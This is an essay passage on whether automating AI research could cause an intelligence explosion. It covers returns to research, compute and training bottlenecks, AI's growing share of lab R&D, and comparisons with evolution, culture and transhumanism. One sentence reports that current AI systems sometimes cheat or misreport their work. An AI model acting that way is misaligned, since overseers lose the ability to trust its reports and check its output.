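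He therefore finds it plausible that progress will start as a human-speed exponential, then speed up as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit on ability. Only the second phase would be faster than exponential, and it would end because of that limit on the length of rounds, much as faster-than-exponential population growth ended for a definite reason.

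### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback is strong enough to cause a runaway. He argues that sustained acceleration is unusual, so predicting it requires good evidence, which advocates have not provided. His reasons include that good ideas get harder to find, for which he relies on Bloom and colleagues; that the slowest part of a process limits the rest; and that advocates seldom say what they mean by growth in intelligence.

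Ideas do get harder to find, but the important question is how much harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, illustrate this with an imaginary company that has a fixed stock of computers. The company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers.

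If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers write the six in three months and four write the 18 in four and a half. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the following one 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as much work as the last and slow down if it takes more.

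Economists summarise this with the returns to research effort, the number of times that software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The literature also calls this number r, but it is a ratio, not the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r. The two numbers usually differ, though once AI does all the research, one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. The table converts the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected, most of them from Epoch AI, into the work that each doubling needs.

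| Field | Returns to research | Work for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.6 times |
| Learning by trial and error, data needed | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 1.2 times |
| Graphics chips | about 5 | 1.15 times |

Most of these figures are on the explosive side of the line, and even the graphics-chip figure agrees with the 15 per cent implied by Bloom and colleagues' data. The economy as a whole is far on the other side. Its productivity takes roughly 40 years to double, and the research needed to sustain a given rate of growth doubles about every 13 years, so each doubling of productivity takes about eight times as much research as the last. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against a general explosion of technology but much weaker against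 one confined to computing.

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their guess for AI software to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out some kinds of improvement, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power to experiment with. The final range includes values above and below 1, so it leaves the matter open. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reach a similar position after examining three fields of AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three ranges extend below 1, and they warn that their measures of research are very imperfect. For example, they count the authors who published in a field without accounting for how good those authors were.

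Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used these estimates to calculate how quickly a runaway might develop. The 22 authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. They write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research labour, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much more a larger workforce achieves. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the speed is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The averages of the estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

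A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time multiplies what they achieve by 2.6, whereas economists normally expect it to less than double because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The estimates don't separate out the growth of computing power, which may explain part of this. Historical data usually determine the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone, so one can set λ to 1 and keep the ratio. Progress then becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. The uncertainty in the ratio matters much more than this correction, because if the ratio is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress never becomes ten times as fast.

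### Bottlenecks

If AI did 95 per cent of research instantly and the rest took as long as it does now, research would go only 20 times faster, which illustrates Thorstad's point about the slowest part of a process. For research to keep accelerating, the remaining share would have to keep shrinking.

Computing power for experiments may be such a bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether more thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, an explosion is possible with a fixed stock of computers. If it can't, adding more artificial researchers speeds up progress only to a limit, because they all need the same computers for their experiments. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could have set it off, which nobody has observed.

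The data are not enough to tell which case is real. Chan and colleagues report that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can often learn from much smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, although that doesn't help if the experiments must keep growing with the models.

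Training time is the other obvious bottleneck, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could divide each gain in efficiency between speed and size. If a new method made training 30 times more efficient, for instance, a developer could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Enough gains split this way would shorten training runs to almost nothing, so Eth and Davidson expect the bottleneck to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

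This reply depends on what Ord doubts. The published evidence does not show how short a useful round can get, and he suggests that policymakers might require companies to report their generation times. His argument seems right about a finite-time singularity, because no physical process can take zero time. The minimum round length matters less to the practical question of whether AI might improve a thousandfold in a year. That would take about ten doublings, so if each round doubled ability, rounds of about five weeks would be short enough.

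Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, answer the bottleneck objection by considering research outside software as well. In their model, research in one industry raises the productivity of research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single industry could produce explosive growth alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result as long as automation of the others advances fast enough.

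The six-year figure deserves little weight, because Ord's result applies to growth equations like these, in which gains feed back at once, whereas a factory takes years to build. An earlier Forethought piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. By these estimates, the slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating.

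### What is supposed to be growing?

Thorstad's complaint about intelligence is harder to answer, because whether AI progress is exponential can depend on which of two reasonable scales is used. A standard chess rating, for example, is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Ord shows that the finite-time singularity, at least, remains after a change of this kind, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But other scales give different answers. His example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which would become infinite on the day its accuracy reached 100 per cent, even though nothing dramatic had happened and the system might still lack abilities that the test never measured. METR's widely used measure of AI progress, the length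 of the tasks that a system can complete, behaves in a rather similar way.

This also limits attempts to watch for a runaway directly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the exponent r from records of benchmark scores and computing power, and converts limits on power, cooling and bandwidth into ceilings on growth. The ceilings are useful, since a company can measure the power its data centre draws. The estimate of r is less reliable because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. If ability follows the equation with r = 2, the square of ability follows it with r = 1.5, and few people could say whether a benchmark measures ability or its square.

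Most of the recent models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, the number of artificial researchers that a given stock of computers can run. Ord objects that this describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He still treats it as a lower bound, because AI researchers could choose to make themselves smarter whenever that helped more. Chan and colleagues add that perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, in which case gains in quality would matter more than the models allow.

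### Fast progress without a runaway

Progress can speed up a lot without each advance speeding up the next, though people often call any great acceleration an "intelligence explosion." When a company first automates its research, it replaces a few thousand people with a much larger artificial workforce, and progress jumps. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research.

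The size of the jump is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computation as present ones. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, roughly the number the leading companies already employ.

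Eth and Davidson also calculate how a fizzle would unfold. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year, which is somewhat like the present pace of AI progress with new hardware included. If the first doubling takes three days and the returns are 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, the second about a year and a half, and the third about one year. But with returns of 3 and a first doubling of a month, the formula reaches infinity in about 81 days.

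Five years of AI progress in one year would be hard for a government to deal with even if the acceleration then fizzled out. Ord makes the same point about a tenfold speed-up that never accelerates further, which would still fit a decade of progress into each year. But whether progress fizzles or runs away matters for what happens next, because people would have more time to deal with each new advance in a fizzle and less in a runaway.

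### How much of the research AI does now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this work, say that AI companies have not reached this threshold but that the newest systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and Althoff's paper has nine authors, two of whom work at METR. METR (2026) says it is interested in the subject because it needs to know whether AI progress, already rapid for five years, is about to speed up.

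AI does more of the work inside the companies than it used to. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote code and documents by hand between 2021 and 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that edited whole files. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

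These are the company's own estimates, and the 26 per cent relies on ratings by its own models. Even if the estimates are right, the share of work done by AI doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time and people did the rest as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The share might also include work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. But the share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, so it won't stay at 26 for long, and at 90 per cent the same calculation gives a tenfold speedup.

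Researchers have taken up these tools quickly. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, though spending does not measure what researchers gained from the tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of programmers suggests that output can grow much more slowly than activity. It found rises of up to 180 per cent in coding and 30 per cent in releases. If both figures describe the same programmers, each doubling of coding produced only about 19 per cent more releases, presumably because people still had to review the code, decide what to build and persuade customers to use it. An AI company can avoid some of these delays, since it is its own customer and can often test a change to a model within hours, but it still has to wait for computers.

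Chan and colleagues think the evidence points towards much more automation soon. The best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. The length of the tasks they can complete has recently doubled about every three months, and extending that trend suggests that by mid-2028 they could complete projects that take experts several months. The same systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. A company would need to trust them much more before it let them run a whole project unsupervised.

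Forecasters who know this evidence well still disagree. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel hosted later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

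Patel changed his mind largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about reasoning but weaker evidence about a runaway, because a computer can check a proof almost instantly and a mathematician needs no laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that the methods behind recent gains in mathematics and coding depend on fast, reliable feedback, which is slower and more expensive to get in fields such as biology. AI research falls somewhere between, since a machine can test small changes in minutes but large models take months to train. Erdil's forecast makes most sense if the slow steps matter a great deal, and Patel's if AI can find a way around them.

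## Why might intelligence outside biology outpace evolution?

The argument for an intelligence explosion compares each machine with the designers who built it. Some of its supporters also compared machines with the natural selection that produced human brains. Vinge wrote that animals adapt mainly through natural selection, in which a design succeeds or fails in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and drop a bad plan before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines could run these imagined trials much faster still.

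Evolution tests variations through survival and reproduction, so darker wings spread through a moth population only if birds eat more of the paler moths. A person can test an action by imagining it first, and someone who pictures falling through the ice on a lake can walk round it instead. Computers can run some kinds of trial much faster than people can. In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years.

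But imagined trials are only as reliable as the model behind them. The rules of Go are complete, so a simulated game is a real game. Nobody has complete rules for a living cell, and a machine that tests drugs on a poor model of one will quickly reach wrong answers. Natural selection is slow but doesn't have this problem, because its trials take place in the real world. Vinge's argument is therefore strong in fields where people can simulate accurately or check answers easily, and much weaker elsewhere.

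### Genes, culture and robots

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, made an explicitly evolutionary argument for this idea. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that people have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture, and that culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and recently machines. By his account, culture already holds far more information than genes do and changes much faster, but it can't survive without living people until robots can do everything people do.

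In *Mind Children* (1988), excerpted on organism.earth, Hans Moravec thought that DNA would find itself "out of a job", and he called this a "genetic takeover". The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who speculated that the first life consisted of growing crystals and that DNA later replaced them.

The takeover would be complete only when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. AI systems now write much software, but people still run the factories that make their chips, and the mines and power stations those factories depend on. So far, culture has sped up but still depends on biology.

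Moravec expected robots to have the brainpower of a reptile in the 2000s, learn from experience like a small mammal in the 2010s, and simulate their tasks in the 2020s. Before cooking beef Stroganoff, a robot of the 2020s would practice many times in simulation, and each time its simulated elbow hit a cabinet, it would become less likely to repeat the movement. By the 2030s robots would reason as well as people. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he added that they would then escape both the slow pace of human learning and "even slower biological evolution".

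Moravec had also noticed that it was fairly easy to make computers reason and extremely hard to make them perceive. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, so the brain is much better organised for the older skills. This observation has held up better than his timetable. AI can solve open problems in mathematics, but no robot in common household use can cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

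Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was also a poor guide. He compared the circuits that detect edges and motion in the retina with computer vision programs, put the retina at a billion calculations per second, and scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain. By that measure, the $1,599 graphics card that fell far short of Kurzweil's curve has the computing power of eight brains. Either the estimate is much too low or most of the difficulty lies in the software, and probably both.

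### What a machine could have that a brain lacks

Kurzweil similarly describes evolution as moving from DNA to technology when its pace became too fast for biology. He thinks machines would be better at thinking partly because their signals travel faster. He estimates that electronic circuits are more than ten million times faster than the connections between neurons.

The ten-million-fold speed advantage applies to individual parts rather than whole systems. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once, whereas each circuit on a chip does the calculations for many connections in turn. Current chatbots produce perhaps twenty times as many words per second as a person speaking, which is far short of ten million. Moravec imagined a mind running 10,000 times faster after being moved into a computer. To that mind, a friend's five-second sentence would seem to last about 14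 hours.

Computers can also be much larger than brains. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and an adult's brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, whereas a computer can fill a building. Larger machines have longer internal delays because no signal travels faster than light, but a signal still crosses a 300-metre data centre in under two millionths of a second, while a nerve signal takes several thousandths of a second to cross a brain.

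An even more important advantage of machines is that they can copy what they learn. People don't pass on what they learn through their genes, so every child has to start again. Kurzweil gives the example of a speech-recognition program that his company spent years training on thousands of hours of recordings. Anyone could then download the trained program in seconds, whereas each person who wants to speak French has to learn it.

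People can also redesign machines deliberately, whereas natural selection can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap in that layer, which is why everyone has a blind spot. An engineer would move the fibres behind the cells. Moravec borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and argued that people had given the watchmaker "partial sight".

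In a StarTalk interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Geoffrey Hinton compared two ways to train a neural network. One is to strengthen a single connection slightly, check whether the answers improve, and keep the "mutation" if they do. With a billion connections, each needing many changes, this would take practically forever. Developers instead use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error and calculates for every connection at once whether strengthening or weakening it would help.

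Like natural selection, backpropagation still moves in small steps that help immediately. Engineers supply the foresight, because they can change the size of the network, the training data or the training method. But they don't design the trained network, which Hinton describes as a trillion numbers, and nobody quite knows how those numbers work. In this respect engineers resemble animal breeders, who choose the conditions and judge the results without understanding everything in between.

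### Copies that share their learning

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) argues that digital networks can share what they learn more easily than people can, because they can be copied exactly. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of one network and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates how it would change its connections, and the system applies the average change to every copy, so each one learns from all the data. Two people can't do this, because the connections in their brains don't correspond exactly. They have to learn from each other's speech or writing, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

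On a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. Speech carries about 40 bits a second, so a person would need about 800 years to say as much. The comparison overstates the gap, since much of what the copies exchange is redundant and a few words can tell an educated listener a great deal. In the 2025 abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he estimated that digital minds share information millions of times more efficiently than people. The figure is rough, but even a small fraction of it would be enough for his argument.

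Copies of a model share what they learn mostly during training. The connections in the copies that people talk to usually stay fixed between updates, so a chatbot that learns something useful from one user does not normally pass it on to the others.

Exact copying also takes a lot of power and very precise manufacturing, because two chips can run the same network identically only if every transistor is clearly on or off. A brain-like analog device could use small electric currents to do the arithmetic, less precisely but with far less power. The learned connections would then suit only that device. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge would be lost when the device failed.

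An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 5 megawatt-hours over thirty years. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about what 245 brains use in thirty years. Later models have needed far more. But a model needs to be trained only once, after which developers can run as many copies as they have computers for, while every person must be educated separately. According to justunsix's *Frontiers of AI*, a listener's notes on Hinton's 2025 Toronto lecture, Hinton concluded that digital computation is preferable where energy is available.

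People seem to learn much more from each experience than large language models do, so Hinton's argument is weaker where experience is scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of war. As he points out in the StarTalk interview, a person has about a hundred trillion connections and lives for only two or three billion seconds, or tens of thousands of connections for each second of life. A large language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience.

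### Fifty thousand years for one gene

In a population of 10,000 people, each with two copies of a given gene, a new mutation begins as one copy in 20,000. If it gives a 1 per cent advantage, the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by 1 per cent each generation. The new version then needs ln(20,000)/0.01, or about 990 generations, to make up half of all copies, and about 990 more until only one old copy is left. The whole process takes nearly 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation. Chance eliminates about 98 per cent of such mutations while they are still rare.

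OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, at intervals of about two and a half years. A mildly useful gene takes roughly 20,000 times as long to spread through a population.

The comparison is loose and in several ways unfair to evolution. The 50,000 years is how long a change takes to reach everyone after it arises. The equivalent for a trained model is the time needed to copy it onto more computers, which may be hours. The years spent inventing the model should instead be compared with the time a useful mutation takes to appear. Natural selection also works on many genes at once, while a new AI model changes everything together. Finally, evolution began without any brains, whereas AI developers began with a large body of human writing and with engineers whom evolution had already produced.

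Stronger advantages spread much faster. The same calculation gives about 10,000 years for an advantage of 5 per cent. The ability to digest milk as an adult became common in northern Europe over roughly that period, after people there began keeping dairy animals. *Has Human Evolution Stopped?* (Templeton, 2010) argues that cultural innovations have driven rapid genetic change of this kind, because culture forms much of the environment that people adapt to.

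Population growth also speeds up genetic evolution. Eight billion people produce 800,000 times as many new mutations as 10,000 people do, although a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage would need about 4,700 generations to spread among them all. According to *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity*, researchers have estimated that human genomic evolution over the last 40,000 years has been more than 100 times as fast as before. If that is right, culture has so far both overtaken human genetic evolution and sped it up.

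### Arrowheads, finches and pop songs

Most people accept that culture changes faster than bodies do, but until recently nobody had checked systematically. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates for animal bodies. He measured both in darwins. One darwin is growth or shrinkage by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a million years.

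Both kinds of rate fall as the measurement period gets longer. If a bird's beak grows by 3 per cent in a wet year and shrinks back in a dry one, its rate of change is about 30,000 darwins over the wet year but zero over the two years together. A fair comparison has to use the same interval for both kinds of rate, so Perreault fitted a line to each set of data.

The table compares the typical changes his lines imply with the growth in calculations per dollar that Epoch AI measured for graphics processors from 2006 to 2021.

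| Interval | Animal bodies | Artefacts | Calculations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 year | 1.5% | 2.2% | 32% |
| 15 years | 3% | 7% | 6,300% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | no data |

Over a month, all three columns are surprisingly close. Culture is about one and a half times as fast as biology over a year and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. The differences grow because beaks and arrowheads often change back, while calculations per dollar kept rising for fifteen years. Much of technology's advantage over evolution seems to come from this steady direction, not from larger steps.

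The table also compares unlike things. The best length for an arrowhead doesn't change much, so there is no reason to make one 64 times as long, but almost everyone wants cheaper computing. No unit measures general ability across animals, tools and AI systems. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently grown at a rate of nearly three million darwins, but task length measures something quite different from the size of a beak.

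Perreault thinks his result partly explains why history appears to speed up. Archaeologists usually measure recent change over shorter intervals than ancient change, and shorter intervals give higher rates. The same bias may affect the lists of milestones that Modis, Panov and Kurzweil used, since their recent entries are also much closer together.

Modern culture may change more slowly than it seems to. Lambert and colleagues (2020), whose study was reported in Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, analysed 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal. They tracked features such as loud guitars, engine power and article subjects. These features changed at about the same rates as traits in Darwin's finches, two moth species and a snail. Armand Leroi, a co-author, attributes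 this to people's love of the familiar. Guitar rock goes in and out of fashion, but the know-how for making it is always available.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lambert and colleagues chose animals that biologists had studied in the hope of observing evolution, so their biological rates are near the top of the range, while Perreault used a much broader sample. Lambert and colleagues also accept that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms.

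Neither method measures the arrival of something new. Sixty years of slow change in car wheelbases, for example, can't show how quickly cars replaced horses. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil mostly make claims about such arrivals. These measurements are good evidence against the idea that everything in modern life is accelerating, but weak evidence about what a new kind of mind would do.

### Does intelligence need living cells?

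None of these advantages would matter if only living brains could be intelligent. Functionalists think different materials can support the same abilities. Octopuses provide some evidence for this, since they solve problems with nervous systems very unlike ours, and our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago.

Moravec used an imaginary operation to argue that a mind could move from a brain to a computer. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that produces the same signals, and removes the layer only when the two match. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the patient, awake throughout, is running on a computer. If every replacement gives the same signals, it is hard to see at which layer the patient's abilities could disappear. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce each layer closely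 enough, which is one of the points critics dispute. Even if it can, matching signals would guarantee the patient's behaviour but not their experience.

Vinge reports that participants in a 1992 workshop on brain hardware generally agreed that minds can exist without biology. But the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", so it was unlikely to attract a neutral group.

The philosopher John Searle objected in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with a story about a person in a room who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook to answer written Chinese questions so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is answering. Searle argued that the person understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer following a program is in the same position. A common reply is that the room as a whole understands, although the person doesn't. Either way, the answers are excellent,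 so even if Searle is right, a machine might design better chips than any engineer without understanding them.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians' understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His reasoning was that mathematicians can still see that such a statement is true. Critics answer that the statement is certain only if the rules are consistent, and that people have no proof that their own reasoning is consistent.

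Penrose's argument doesn't rule out a computer finding proofs that exist, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't strictly refute it. But they make it much less important in practice, because machines have solved famous problems that defeated mathematicians, whatever special insight mathematicians have.

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that thinking can't be independent of what it runs on, because real information processing needs energy and the amount depends on the material. This is a good objection to the idea that a mind could run on anything. It is weaker against silicon, because high energy use makes machine intelligence expensive but not impossible. Thagard and Hinton largely agree about the energy requirements, but differ over how much they matter if somebody is willing to pay for the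 energy.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. People can separate a computer's program from the machine, but it is much harder to separate what brain cells do from what they are made of, and the cells constantly work to keep themselves alive. *Mortal Computation* (2023) takes a similar view of living systems and suggests that human-level artificial intelligence may need the same union of software and hardware. Seth does not make that claim about intelligence, which he treats as a separate question from consciousness, and he accepts that machines could become much more intelligent without having any experiences.

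That separation is also the best reply to most of these critics. A machine that outperforms people at research would speed up research whether or not it felt anything. Consciousness would matter a great deal to someone hoping to survive Moravec's operation and to anyone deciding how to treat the machine, but it would have much less effect on the pace of change.

Fisher and Severini describe the possibility of non-biological intelligence as a philosophical dispute that technical expertise can't settle. That view was reasonable when they published it in January 2025, and it still holds for consciousness. For performance, the dispute now seems largely settled in mathematics and much of programming, but it remains open in work that involves the physical world or gives slow and unclear feedback.

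### What machines still take from people

Language models learn largely by predicting the next word in documents that people wrote. Hinton compares this to the early Go programs that copied experts' moves, which could never become much better than the experts and eventually ran out of games to copy. Later programs surpassed all human players by playing against themselves. He thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning from their own beliefs. If a conclusion contradicts something else the model believes, at least one belief or one step in the reasoning is wrong, and the model can learn from that without new data.

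However, a contradiction doesn't show which belief is wrong, so a model could remove it by dropping the true one. Beliefs can also be consistent without being true, like the events in a carefully plotted novel. The method should work best in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, and the most impressive results have come there. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May an AI solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

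People had developed that branch of mathematics, asked the question and decided what counts as a proof. But human mathematicians inherit all of that too, and a person who grew up without any culture would prove nothing. It matters more whether machines can add to the inheritance without people's help. They increasingly can in mathematics, but in medicine they still need patients and human-run laboratories.

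The psychologist Gary Marcus rejected Hinton's description of these systems as new beings. He called them "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, and said that a person builds a model of the world through lived experience while a language model memorises the internet. His objection is strong where knowledge comes from living in the world, but it applies less well to mathematics, because a machine that had only memorised could not have solved problems nobody had solved before.

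Hinton partly agrees about the role of experience. In the StarTalk interview, he says that machines may need experiences quite like ours, perhaps including mortality, to write something that means a great deal to people, but he doesn't think anyone knows yet. Designing chips and proving theorems, the kind of work that matters most to Vinge's argument, probably requires much less of that experience than writing a great novel.

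## How does transhumanism make leaving biology part of evolution?

Moravec and Hinton compared machines with brains to work out what machines might be able to do. Transhumanists usually start from people, and many argue that humanity is now responsible for the next stage of evolution. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, did not want to leave biology behind. Later writers who did want to leave it also described evolution as a series of stages, and added new ones at the end.

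### Huxley's essay

Julian Huxley wrote the word "transhumanism" in his private notes on 11 February 1951, according to *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025). He had just come across a version of it in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, and he proposed it as a name for "the religion of the future". He had been calling his outlook "evolutionary humanism", but he believed "evolutionary" made people think of the past. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had used *transhumanisme* in 1937, but for an ideology that would unite different groups of people. Huxley used the word in a lecture in Washington that April, and reached a wider public in 1957 with the five-page essay *Transhumanism*, which opened his book *New Bottles for New Wine*.

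Huxley begins the essay by claiming that, after a thousand million years of evolution, "the universe is becoming conscious of itself". He means that people are made of the same stuff as everything else and have begun to understand how they came to exist. He adds that this may also have happened on the planets of other stars.

Julian Huxley moves directly from human understanding to human responsibility. He writes that it is as if man had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked and without any training. Man can't refuse the job, Huxley argues, because he is already determining the future direction of evolution on Earth, whether he knows it or not.

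Huxley is right that people affect evolution without meaning to. Farmers and fishing fleets, for example, change which species survive. But affecting evolution is different from directing it, and humanity has no single office where anyone could make a decision and have a staff carry it out, as a managing director can. Huxley relies mostly on the managing director metaphor to get from influence to duty.

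The job Huxley describes is surprisingly gentle. He wants people to explore human nature as thoroughly as they have explored the globe, because most of them develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual abilities. He thinks ordinary children can come to love mathematics or painting with the right teaching, and he asks why people shouldn't learn mystical ecstasy as they learn tennis. He also wants handsome towns, since he considers depressing ones "immoral", and he wants people to treat understanding and enjoyment as ends in themselves. The essay doesn't mention thinking machines or artificial organs.

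Huxley defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A few lines later, he predicts an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a member of the extinct species *Homo erectus*. These statements seem to conflict, and scholars disagree about which to stress. Nasser Zakariya, a scholar of rhetoric, thinks Huxley wanted people to overcome national and cultural barriers and use a fixed store of human potential. Dunér replies that Huxley also wanted to change human bodies and brains. In 1942, Huxley wrote that breeding might push intelligence beyond its present upper limit. Zakariya's reading fits Huxley's essay, which is almost entirely about abilities people already have, but Dunér's fits Huxley's work as a whole.

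### Three phases of one process

The essay relies on a three-phase scheme that Huxley set out more fully elsewhere in the book. *Latter-Day Saints* (1958), a review in The Spectator, summarised it. In the cosmic phase, clouds of hydrogen slowly gathered into stars and planets. In the biological phase, natural selection produced the species, including humans. In the present psychosocial phase, human life changes through shared knowledge and culture rather than genes. Huxley regarded all three as parts of a single natural process.

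He had held a version of this view for forty years. In 1917 he drew a graph showing bodily and mental progress as separate lines. Overall progress speeds up at a "critical point", where mental abilities begin to matter more for survival than bodily ones. He believed that change had accelerated ever since, and that evolution could sometimes pass quite quickly to a new kind of organisation, as it had when life began.

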